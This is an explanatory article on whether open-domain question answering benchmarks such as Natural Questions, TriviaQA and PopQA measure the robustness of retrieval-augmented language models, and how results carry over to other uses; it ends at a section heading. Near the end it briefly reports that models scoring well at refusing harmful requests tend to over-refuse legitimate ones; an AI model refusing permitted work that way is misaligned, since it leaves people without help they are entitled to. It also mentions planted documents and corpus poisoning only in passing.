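# How well open-domain question answering benchmarks measure the robustness of retrieval-augmented language models, and what wider benchmarks add

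## Retrieval-augmented models and the question sets used to test them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents from an outside collection, and a language model answers with those documents in its input. The collection, or knowledge source, can be Wikipedia, the web, a company's help centre, a database or a code repository. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They began their tests with open-domain question answering, in which the system receives factual questions on any subject without an accompanying passage and must find or remember the answers. Researchers still use this task to study how retrieving the wrong documents affects the answers.

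### One query through the system

Before anyone asks a question such as "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", the system's builders cut the collection into passages short enough to compare with a question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020), the source of that example, cuts Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words and puts the article's title in front of each. In early trials, these fixed blocks worked better than natural paragraphs. However, a block can start or stop in the middle of a thought, so *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) keeps each passage inside one section of its article.

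A retriever then ranks the passages. Sparse retrievers match words: BM25, the standard one, gives weight to the words that question and passage share. A passage that answers the example question describes the actor Sala Baker as known for playing "the villain Sauron". It shares the title of the films with the question, as do many useless passages, but it doesn't contain "bad guy". Dense retrievers compare learned vectors instead. One neural network turns the question $q$ into a list of 768 numbers, another does the same for each passage $p$, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

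$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)$$

Training on questions paired with passages that answer them raises the scores of these pairs above those of mismatched pairs, so "bad guy" can end up close to "villain". A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system computes all the passage vectors once, in advance.

Dense retrieval has its own weakness in matching exact names. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) asked their system when "Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down" came out. With dense retrieval, it gave the release date of an earlier book in the series, while BM25 found the right book. Their vectors had only 128 dimensions, too few to store much detail of this kind.

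The top-ranked passages, anywhere from one to a hundred depending on the system, go into the model's input along with the question, and the model generates an answer. In one version of the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the generator scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ separately for each retrieved passage $z$, and the retriever's confidence in the passage sets its weight:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

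They trained the question encoder and the generator together. Later systems often skip this training. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, for instance, Park and Lee (2024) give an off-the-shelf model five passages along with the question.

### How retrieval can spoil a right answer

A model can also answer some questions without retrieval, using facts stored in its trained weights, known as parametric knowledge. On one test set, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably through some mixture of parametric knowledge and partial clues in the passages.

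Retrieved documents can also conflict with what a model has memorized. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, a model long since superseded, on about 14,000 questions, with and without a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. Retrieval turned a wrong answer into a right one on 17% of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. Because GPT-3 alone had answered only about 34% of the questions correctly, that 10% was roughly three in ten of its correct answers. For example, GPT-3 alone correctly gave Michael Shelley's occupation as singer-songwriter, but it answered "applied mathematician" when given a retrieved paragraph about a mathematician of the same name.

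Bad search results explain most of this. The retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer for only 14% of the questions that retrieval turned from right to wrong, compared with 88% of those it turned from wrong to right. Retrieval helped most with questions about obscure subjects, while GPT-3 did as well or better from memory on well-known ones. So the amount of harm a test can detect depends partly on how many of its questions the model can answer without retrieval.

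### Where the questions came from

Six question sets recur in this literature. It helps to sort them by who wrote the questions and what the writer knew at the time.

The questions in Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MS MARCO all come from web search. For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues gave annotators anonymised Google queries, each with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. The annotators marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short one, if the page had them. A sample question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?" (Zone Improvement Plan). RAG papers generally use a smaller version by Lee and colleagues, who kept only the questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 3,610 for testing. They discarded the Wikipedia pages and the long answers, which are arguably closer to what a chatbot writes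 today.

The questions in WebQuestions came from Google's query-suggestion service. *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* (2025) notes that they all start with a wh-word. Every answer is an entry in Freebase, a database of facts. A typical question is "What airport is closer to downtown Houston?"

*MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) contains about a million queries sampled from Bing's search logs, typos included. One query, "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada", is about student aid in Ontario. Human editors wrote answers from around ten web passages per query, or marked the query as unanswerable from those passages. An automatic classifier labelled 53% of the queries as needing a description rather than a name, number or place.

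The people who wrote the questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA already knew the answers. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then gathered documents to support the answers. Quiz questions include hints that someone looking for information would leave out, as in "Who was the female member of the 1980's pop music duo, Eurythmics?" (Annie Lennox).

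To build HotpotQA, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that need both. One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. A reader has to learn from one article that this was Andrew Wood, and from the other that he had sung in Malfunkshun. In one version of the test, the system receives the two right paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors from a keyword search. In the other, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. HotpotQA is still in use, and *KGCaRe* (August 2026) reports results on 500 of its questions.

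Mallen and colleagues generated the questions in PopQA, the set used in the GPT-3 experiment, rather than collecting them from people. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions such as "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" using 16 templates, one for each type of fact. They wanted the subjects to range from obscure to famous because they had found that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions.

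Which retrieval method scores best on a question set can depend on how the questions were written. Lee and colleagues found that their dense retriever beat BM25 by 6 to 19 points on sets whose askers did not know the answer. It lost to BM25 on TriviaQA and SQuAD, whose question writers did know the answer; SQuAD's writers had the answering paragraph in front of them. Part of this pattern was due to a weak retriever. A year later, the dense system of Karpukhin and colleagues put an answer in its top 20 passages for 79% of TriviaQA questions, against 67% for BM25. BM25 stayed ahead on SQuAD (69% against 63%), and they suspected this was because SQuAD's questions copy wording from the passages.

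In all these sets except MS MARCO, the correct answer is a short string, and a program marks a model's response by looking for that string. Auditors have since found defects in both the questions and the answer keys.

### How a 2018 copy of Wikipedia became the standard collection

An open-domain question set does not specify what a system may search, so the builders of the early systems had to choose. DrQA, which Danqi Chen and colleagues described in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), paired a retriever with a reading model to answer questions from a full 2016 copy of Wikipedia. That copy was no longer publicly available when Lee and colleagues built their system in 2019, so they used the copy from 20 December 2018 and split it into 13 million blocks. In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues used the copy from the same date, but removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation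 pages and divided the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. Lewis and colleagues followed their approach the same year.

After that, the collection spread mostly because researchers wanted to compare results. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) reuses the passages "to provide a fair comparison", and *Questions Are All You Need to Train a Dense Passage Retriever* (2022) calls the 100-word split "convention". Park and Lee used the same processed text in 2024, and *Improving Dense Passage Retrieval with Multiple Positive Passages* used the same 21,015,324 passages in 2025. MS MARCO and HotpotQA came with their own collections.

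A shared collection makes retrievers easier to compare, because two that search the same passages differ only in how they search. But the standard collection is one encyclopedia in one language, frozen at one date and with its tables removed. Removing the tables is a loss even for trivia, since Joshi and colleagues traced 7% of the answers to tables or lists in a sample of 100 TriviaQA questions with web evidence. Some questions also can't be answered from Wikipedia alone, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledged when they ran MS MARCO's queries against their Wikipedia index and ignored the web passages supplied with the queries.

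### Three things called robustness

People who write about RAG use "robustness" for at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

One sense of robustness is tolerance of naturally imperfect retrieval. Nobody has tampered with the collection, but the search returns passages that are irrelevant, too numerous or awkwardly ordered, and a robust model keeps its performance anyway. "Retrieval robustness" is used in this sense below. One measure of it is the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval scores at least as well as the answer without it. Imperfect retrieval is common. Park and Lee found that a good dense retriever left the answer out of its top five passages for between 24% of questions (TriviaQA) and 35% (WebQuestions). When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one system had a passage about an Israeli teenager who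 had won first prize in a 2012 contest, and it named the teenager.

Researchers disagree about what a robust model should do when the retrieved passages lack the answer. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, want it to ignore the passages and answer from its own knowledge. Park and Lee want it to reply "unanswerable", so that the system can search again or try something else. A model that correctly names Wilhelm Röntgen from memory therefore passes the first test and fails the second. In practice the two tests rarely conflicted in this way, because the models that Park and Lee tested rarely produced the missing answer from memory (at most about 6% of the time on Natural Questions). Most of them usually made up an answer instead.

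Unfamiliar domains pose a separate problem, because even a correct and relevant document may differ in subject, vocabulary or format from what the retriever and the model have mostly seen. Shen and colleagues gave several models the right context for questions about Amazon products, much of it in JSON, a data format meant for programs. The open models they tested trailed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by more than 14 points.

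Another kind of robustness is resistance to false or planted content. The retrieved document is on topic, but what it states is untrue, either through error or because somebody put it there to mislead. Relevance is no protection, because a well-made fake is highly relevant. The term "adversarial" can be confusing here, because Park and Lee apply it both to documents they generated to distract a model and to passages like the one about the teenager, which nobody planted.

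The standard question sets over the 2018 Wikipedia are most relevant to naturally imperfect retrieval, and even there the result may depend on the material. When Shen and colleagues gave models distracting passages, every model did worse than with no passages, but the drop was minimal on the Amazon questions. They attribute this to the models knowing almost nothing about the products, which left little accuracy to lose. Most of those questions also have yes-or-no answers, so guesses are often right. A model could therefore seem more robust on a product catalogue than on familiar trivia without reading any more carefully. If a company wants an assistant that drafts page-long replies from its own manuals, it is unclear how well a good robustness score on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA would predict a model's robustness in that work.

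## When a result on one benchmark carries over to other uses

Suppose the company with the manuals finds a model whose no-degradation rate on Natural Questions is 0.95, meaning that retrieval made the answer worse on one question in twenty. The company might expect a rate of about 0.95 on its own customers' questions, which assumes that the level of robustness carries over. A more cautious buyer would assume only that the ranking carries over, so that this model will still do better on manuals than a rival that scored 0.90, even if both rates change. The company's engineers might also read the spoiled answers, notice that the model usually copied a name from an irrelevant passage, and build a filter against that. They would be assuming that the assistant fails in the same ways on manuals as on trivia.

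Any of these claims can hold while the others fail. There is a good deal of evidence that rankings carry over, at least for accuracy, and fairly clear evidence that levels often don't. There is very little evidence on whether kinds of failure carry over.

### What the mix of uses does to a score

A deployed system usually handles several task types and knowledge sources, and the proportions in which they occur are its deployment mix. If category $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of all use, and the system's robustness there is $r_t$, then its overall robustness is

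$$R=\sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

A benchmark estimates one $r_t$, or perhaps a few, but none of the shares. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40% of a system's use resembles the benchmark, that the system scores 0.90 there, and that nobody has tested the other 60%. Robustness on the untested part could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 1, so overall robustness lies between 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 and 0.36 + 0.60 = 0.96. The width of this range equals the untested share. Adding more questions of the same kind makes the 0.90 more precise, but the range stays about as wide.

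A score of 0 on the untested part is implausible, since retrieval would have to spoil every answer. If the company assumes at least 0.70 there, the lower end of the range rises to 0.78. But the 0.70 is the company's guess, and it contributes more to the total than the benchmark result does. The guess could also be too low, since a model that knows nothing about the company's products has few right answers for retrieval to spoil.

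Comparing two systems takes less information, because anything that lowers both scores equally leaves their order alone. Even so, a small lead on the tested part can disappear quickly. Take two invented systems. A scores 0.92 on short answers and 0.50 on long ones, while B scores 0.88 and 0.70. If long answers make up a share $w$ of use, then

$$R_A = 0.92 - 0.42w, \qquad R_B = 0.88 - 0.18w$$

and the two are equal at $w = 1/6$. With one long answer in ten, A is still ahead, 0.878 to 0.862. With one in three, B leads by 0.82 to 0.78. A benchmark of short questions would favour A in every case, and the company would need to know roughly how often its customers want long answers before it could tell whether that was the right choice.

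Two uses can have the same failure rate but different kinds of failure. Suppose retrieval spoils 100 of 1,000 answers to short questions and 100 of 1,000 answers to questions about manuals, so the no-degradation rate is 0.90 for both. In 80 of the short-question failures, the model names someone who appears in an irrelevant passage. Only 10 of the manual failures are of this kind, and in most of the others the model leaves out a condition that applies to one version of the product. A filter that catches every irrelevant passage would raise the rate to 0.98 on short questions but only to 0.91 on manuals.

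### Construct and external validity

A benchmark can mislead the company in two ways. It may fail to measure the property it is named for, which is a problem of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. This happens, for example, when the marking program rejects a correct answer because its wording differs from the answer key. The benchmark may also measure the property well in one setting when the result doesn't hold in another, which is a problem of external validity. For example, a model may cope with irrelevant encyclopedia passages but not with irrelevant product data.

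In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no dataset can stand in for a general ability. The title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum said to hold everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. The paper's criticism focuses on ImageNet, an image recognition dataset, and GLUE, a set of language understanding tests.

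Raji and colleagues' argument depends on the distinction between describing a task in words and specifying it with a set of inputs and their correct outputs. In machine learning, the dataset usually ends up defining the task, but people still make claims as broad as the description. This would matter less if developers had chosen the data systematically to cover the description, but Raji and colleagues thought the tasks looked more like "samples of convenience", put together from whatever the developers could easily get.

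Retrieval robustness fits this pattern fairly well. The description covers imperfect retrieval of any kind, but the dataset is often a few thousand short-answer questions over the 2018 Wikipedia. However, the criticism does not apply to a researcher who claims only that a model is robust on Natural Questions, and Raji and colleagues did not deny that benchmarks are useful. Their position paper also gives reasons to doubt that narrow results transfer but does not measure how often they do.

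*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports how often benchmark papers address whether their results carry over to other uses. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing a language model benchmark. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, while 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. A company would probably care most that 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

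These percentages are rough, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark may also be valid even if its authors never argued that it was. One example from the review is AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so good scores on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Similarly, in open-domain question answering, scores on the usual version of Natural Questions, which limits answers to five tokens, may not predict how well a model copes with bad passages while writing a page.

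### Agreement between question-answering benchmarks

These are only reasons to doubt that results carry over, and the strongest evidence that they do concerns rankings. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), Liu, Lee and colleagues compared 32 question-answering benchmarks to see whether years of work on a few popular datasets had produced improvements that help only on those datasets.

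They used the word concurrence for the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same modelling approaches alike. A modelling approach is a network design together with a training procedure. To compute concurrence, one takes a set $\mathcal{A}$ of approaches, trains each of them on the training questions of benchmark $B_1$ and scores it on that benchmark's test questions. This gives a list of scores $P_1$. Doing the same with $B_2$ gives $P_2$, and

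$$\mathrm{CONCUR}(B_1,B_2;\mathcal{A}) = \mathrm{CORR}(P_1,P_2)$$

One of the correlations they used is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of approaches. If $C$ pairs come out in the same order on both benchmarks and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Liu and colleagues compared 20 approaches, which make 190 pairs. As a rough guideline, they called a tau above 0.8 high. At that level, the two benchmarks put more than nine in ten pairs in the same order.

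People wrote the questions for six of the benchmarks in the central comparison: SQuAD, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, NewsQA (news articles), DROP (questions that need arithmetic) and QAMR (very short passages). The lowest tau between any two of them was 0.69, for Natural Questions and DROP, which means that about 29 of the 190 pairs swapped places. The highest was 0.94, for SQuAD and QAMR, where about 6 pairs did. Tau was at least 0.80 for twelve of the fifteen combinations, and the other three all involve DROP.

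Tau between SQuAD and Natural Questions was 0.84, which is more agreement than earlier results on these datasets would suggest. The way people wrote the questions affected how BM25 compared with dense retrievers, but it made little difference here.

Liu and colleagues then tested how far they could shrink SQuAD's training set before agreement between the rankings dropped. Cutting it from 88,000 questions to 20,000 hardly changed the ranking, which had a tau of 0.94 with the ranking from the full SQuAD and 0.81 with the one from Natural Questions. With only 1,000 training questions, these values fell to 0.77 and 0.63. The researchers kept all of the roughly 10,000 test questions throughout, so the result does not justify using a small test set.

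The rankings did disagree on bAbI, a suite of small tasks that a program generates from a simulated toy world. Approaches tended to score either almost perfectly or close to chance on these tasks, so the scores gave little information about how the approaches rank. The same could happen with a robustness benchmark that has become too easy. If the models all score 0.98 or 0.99, a buyer can learn almost nothing from the scores about which will do better on harder material.

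They also built some very odd benchmarks. One consists of Wikidata facts strung together without grammar, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur", and it ranked the approaches much as SQuAD does. Another has passages of random words. Its ranking agreed with SQuAD's for older approaches but not for pretrained ones, which start from a network already trained on large amounts of text. So a benchmark evidently needn't look like its target to rank systems correctly, and the company can't dismiss Wikipedia trivia just because its own manuals look different. But hardly anyone would accept a string of Wikidata facts as a test of reading, so agreement in ranking does not show that two benchmarks measure the same ability.

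The study by Liu and colleagues differs from RAG in several ways. It supplied the passage with every question, so no retriever was involved. The approaches it tested date from 2016 to 2020 and are extractive, which means that they answer by marking a stretch of the passage. They can't write a page or fall back on a remembered answer when the passage is useless. Liu and colleagues also retrained every approach on every benchmark, which suits a comparison of techniques but doesn't match the situation of a company that buys a finished model. They noted that a model trained only on SQuAD does badly on other benchmarks.

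The choice of approaches probably raised the agreement as well. Of the 20, the ten without pretraining answered 65% to 73% of SQuAD's questions exactly right, and the ten with it answered 81% to 89%. If every pretrained approach outscores every approach without pretraining on both benchmarks, 100 of the 190 pairs must agree, and ordering the rest at random would still give a tau of about 0.53. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues also reported high agreement within each group. But buyers often have to choose between systems that are closer in accuracy than these were.

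### The same models on new text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and tested them, without retraining, on four new sets of questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions under nearly the same conditions as for the original SQuAD, with the same instructions and interface. Only the source of the passages changed. One set used fresh Wikipedia articles, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

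They scored answers with F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key on a scale from 0 to 100. They also fitted a straight line to predict each model's new score from its SQuAD score. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that this line accounts for.

| New passages | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, humans | Slope of the line | $R^2$ |
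|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The models scored almost the same on the new Wikipedia articles as on the original test, with an average difference of 1.5 points and an $R^2$ of 0.99. So years of competition on that test had not made its scores misleading for new material of the same kind.

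SQuAD predicted how models would rank on the other sources better than it predicted their scores. SQuAD scores overestimated performance on Amazon reviews by 17 points on average, but a company that used them only to choose a model would usually have chosen well. The slopes above 1 mean that weak models lost more than strong ones. For example, one version of an older model called BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2 on the Amazon questions, while a variant of XLNet, one of the best models of the time, fell from 94.9 to 85.7.

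Some models did not follow the trend. The original XLNet ranked first on SQuAD but fifth on the Amazon questions, and it lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times questions, where a typical model lost about 4. A trend that fits 100 models well can therefore still mispredict the one somebody plans to deploy. Training on more varied data could also raise a model above the trend. Delphi, a model trained on six question-answering datasets, did better on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model from the SQuAD leaderboard.

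Miller and colleagues also provide rare evidence on kinds of failure by testing whether the new sets were harder because they contained more of the questions that models already found hard. They sorted questions by the type of answer, by how far the grammar of the question differs from that of the answering sentence, and by the reasoning needed. For each sorting, they predicted a model's new score from its score on each category, adjusted for how often the category occurs in the new set. Answer type and grammar explained only a small fraction of the drop, and reasoning explained virtually none of it. The models apparently scored lower within the same categories, so a careful analysis of failures on SQuAD along these lines would have given little warning of what would go wrong on Reddit or Amazon.

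Miller and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, gave every model a passage that contained the answer and asked only for a span of it. The models did not have to search for the passage or write a long answer, so the only difficulty was the change in subject matter.

### Current language models

More recent work on general-purpose language models at first seems to support the view that rankings carry over. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using twelve benchmarks and the 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or work with tools, and the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and finding information in long documents. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an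 average rank correlation of 0.79, and the work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two benchmarks can agree strongly on models from several generations but less well on the few recent models a company would consider. Zhu also tested whether one overall index is enough to predict a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Three factors predicted the score somewhat better than one with the statistical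 methods that fitted best, but one factor did better with another family of methods.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises the same concern about strong models and also reports an exception. It compares how 29 models rank on tests written in a local language with how they rank on a translated version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Tau was 0.87 to 0.89 where the content overlapped with the exam, but 0.51 for facts specific to Sweden, which means about one pair of models in four changed order. A company's private facts are at least as local as these, though a RAG system can look them up.

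Models can rank differently even on tasks that look alike. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares models on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. The models' rankings on the two sets differed noticeably without further training, but were much more similar after some training on each task. Liu and colleagues trained every approach on every benchmark, which removes differences in how familiar a system already is with a type of task. Those differences remain when a company uses a model off the shelf, so the company may see less agreement between benchmarks than Liu and colleagues found.

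Whether a result carries over also depends on the form of the answer, and this is the greatest weakness of short-question benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property they claim to test. Rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. Summarisation was the exception among the abilities. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) also found that news summarisation had the weakest correlations with other tasks. It suggests that the scoring, which counted words shared with a reference summary, may be a cause. If so, a better measure of summaries would reduce the disagreement.

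Desai and colleagues found more signs that scoring affects rankings. They studied what predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike, using benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Sharing a scoring format was a stronger predictor than claiming to measure the same thing (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that use a language model to grade free-form answers mostly grouped together, apart from the others. Open-domain question answering benchmarks usually score answers by string matching, while long answers generally need a human or a model to grade them, so moving from one to the other changes both the task and the scoring. The study's evidence is somewhat indirect for RAG because its sample includes refusal benchmarks.

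In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) ranked 21 retrieval methods on two sets of 400 questions. One set had definite answers and was drawn from sources such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the other was open-ended. With an ordinary measure, the share of the top ten passages that are relevant, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.55. It rose to 0.89 when they split each question into sub-questions and scored each passage by the fraction of sub-questions it answered.

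Consistent rankings under the new measure don't by themselves show that retrieval results carry over, because a measure could rank the methods the same way every time regardless of their quality. The new measure agreed better with human judgements of the final answers, although only modestly (0.39 against 0.26 on open-ended questions). The ranking of the models that write the answers changed with the type of question. Claude Sonnet 4's claims were the best supported by the passages on questions with definite answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the best supported on open-ended ones.

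*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares how systems rank on questions written by people and on questions generated by a model. The two rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed in how much text they retrieved, though agreement varied between datasets. They did not agree on a measure of whether the relevant passages come near the top of the search results, where the rank correlation (tau) averaged 0.08. On the synthetic questions, the search nearly always put the most relevant passage first, which suggests that passages were easier to find for these questions than for real ones. A company that generated test questions from its own manuals could therefore rank systems reasonably well by their answers and still badly underestimate how often its retriever fails.

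### From accuracy to robustness

Almost all of this evidence concerns how good the answers are, or how good the search results are. A no-degradation rate depends on something else, namely how often retrieval makes an individual answer worse. Two benchmarks can agree perfectly about accuracy and disagree about that. Here are invented results for two systems on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks:

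| | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | No-degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, system A | 60 | 80 | 22 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Benchmark 1, system B | 50 | 75 | 30 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Benchmark 2, system A | 60 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark 2, system B | 50 | 75 | 26 | 1 | 0.99 |

Each system's accuracy with retrieval is the same on both benchmarks, and so is its accuracy without retrieval. Yet A is more robust on one benchmark and B on the other. The numbers are plausible. In the GPT-3 experiment by Mallen and colleagues, the net gain of 7 points came with a no-degradation rate of 0.90. If retrieval had corrected 8% of answers and turned 1% from right to wrong, the gain would have been the same, but the rate would have been 0.99.

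Models that answer well may well also tend to resist bad passages, in which case robustness rankings would carry over much as accuracy rankings do. To find out, someone would have to compute the no-degradation rate for the same systems on several tasks and sources and correlate the results, since high correlations among accuracy scores don't establish that robustness rankings carry over.

A high score on one benchmark can also go with poor performance in another use. Desai and colleagues found that models that score well at refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on benchmarks of over-refusal, where the right response is to help. Using retrieved documents involves a similar trade-off, because a model that ignores them all has a no-degradation rate of exactly 1. Such a model might look excellent on Natural Questions, where it can answer many questions without retrieval. It would have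 the same rate on the company's manuals but get nearly every question wrong.

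## Audits of what the common question sets contain

Robustness studies draw on the same few question sets, so a defect in one set affects many studies. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about attacks on RAG systems, reports that researchers commonly test robustness on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and SQuAD.

### Which questions the studies use

Six studies from 2024 to 2026 give more detail. Two of them, by Park and Lee and by Shen and colleagues, were discussed earlier. *RAGGED* (2024) examines how stable RAG systems are, and *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) examines what happens when the wording of the query changes. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) test a defence against planted documents. In *The Powerless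 Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeat a well-known experiment in which Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) added random documents to a model's input.

| Study | Question sets | Knowledge sources |
|---|---|---|
| *RAGGED* | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, BioASQ | Wikipedia, PubMed |
| Shen and colleagues | AmbigQA, MuSiQue, TopiOCQA, SciQ, ePQA | Wikipedia, textbooks, Amazon |
| Park and Lee | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions, PopQA | Wikipedia |
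| *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, BioASQ | Wikipedia, PubMed |
| Dekel and colleagues | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA | Wikipedia |
| Mazuryk and colleagues | Natural Questions | Wikipedia |

The six studies are a convenience sample. Three of them turned up in searches for "Natural Questions", so the table can't show what share of all robustness studies use that set. But it does show how little these six vary. Five use Natural Questions, and Shen and colleagues use AmbigQA, a cleaned-up version of it. All six search Wikipedia. Two add BioASQ, which asks biomedical questions about research articles in the PubMed database. Only Shen and colleagues use a wider range of sets, and they too chose ones with short answers, because long answers are hard to evaluate.

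RAG research as a whole is more varied. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covered 128 highly cited papers published between 2020 and May 2025. It classed 27% of them as "knowledge-intensive tasks", which covers both question answering and fact checking, and another 16% as open-domain question answering. Software engineering accounted for 10% and medicine for 9%. HotpotQA appears in nine of the twenty papers on open-domain question answering. But one paper in the review used a company's old support tickets, and another used product documents and forum questions from the chip maker Infineon, which is much closer to what a company with its own manuals needs. The review included papers from before 2025 only if they had at least 30 citations, so it probably favours popular topics and datasets.

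*Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) reviewed 52 open-domain datasets. Seven of the ten short-answer text sets list Wikipedia as a knowledge source. The review found only one set for long answers, ELI5, which has 272,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It left out specialised subjects such as medicine and law, so researchers have somewhat more choice than these counts suggest.

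### Knowing the answer and losing it

Most of the defects that auditors have found affect how many questions a model can answer without retrieval, or how a program marks the answers. It's easier to see what this does to a robustness score if we split the no-degradation rate into two parts. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Then retrieval can only make an answer worse if the model had it right on its own. Let $m$ be the share of questions that the model gets right without retrieval, and $h$ the share of those that it gets wrong once it sees the documents. Then

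$$\mathrm{NDR} = 1 - m\,h$$

For GPT-3 on PopQA, $m$ was about 0.34 and $h$ about 0.3, which gives the rate of 0.90 mentioned earlier.

When a model can answer more questions from memory, bad passages can turn more correct answers into wrong ones, so a higher $m$ lowers the rate. But a model that is confident in an answer may also be less likely to follow a bad passage, which lowers $h$ and raises the rate. If $m$ doubles, $h$ has to halve to keep the rate the same.

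The evidence on which effect is stronger is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which knew somewhat more than the open models in the study, were also more vulnerable to distracting passages, particularly on common-knowledge questions. Among the open models, though, larger ones tended to resist distraction better. All of these models are now old. Also, a drop in the average score doesn't separate $m$ from $h$.

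The same no-degradation rate can therefore describe very different behaviour. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of trivia questions, but bad documents cause it to answer 5% of those questions wrongly. For a set of questions about a company's manuals, it knows 10% of the answers, and bad documents cause it to answer 40% of those questions wrongly. Its no-degradation rate is 0.96 on both sets, although bad documents are eight times as likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one on the questions about the manuals.

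### Test questions that repeat training questions

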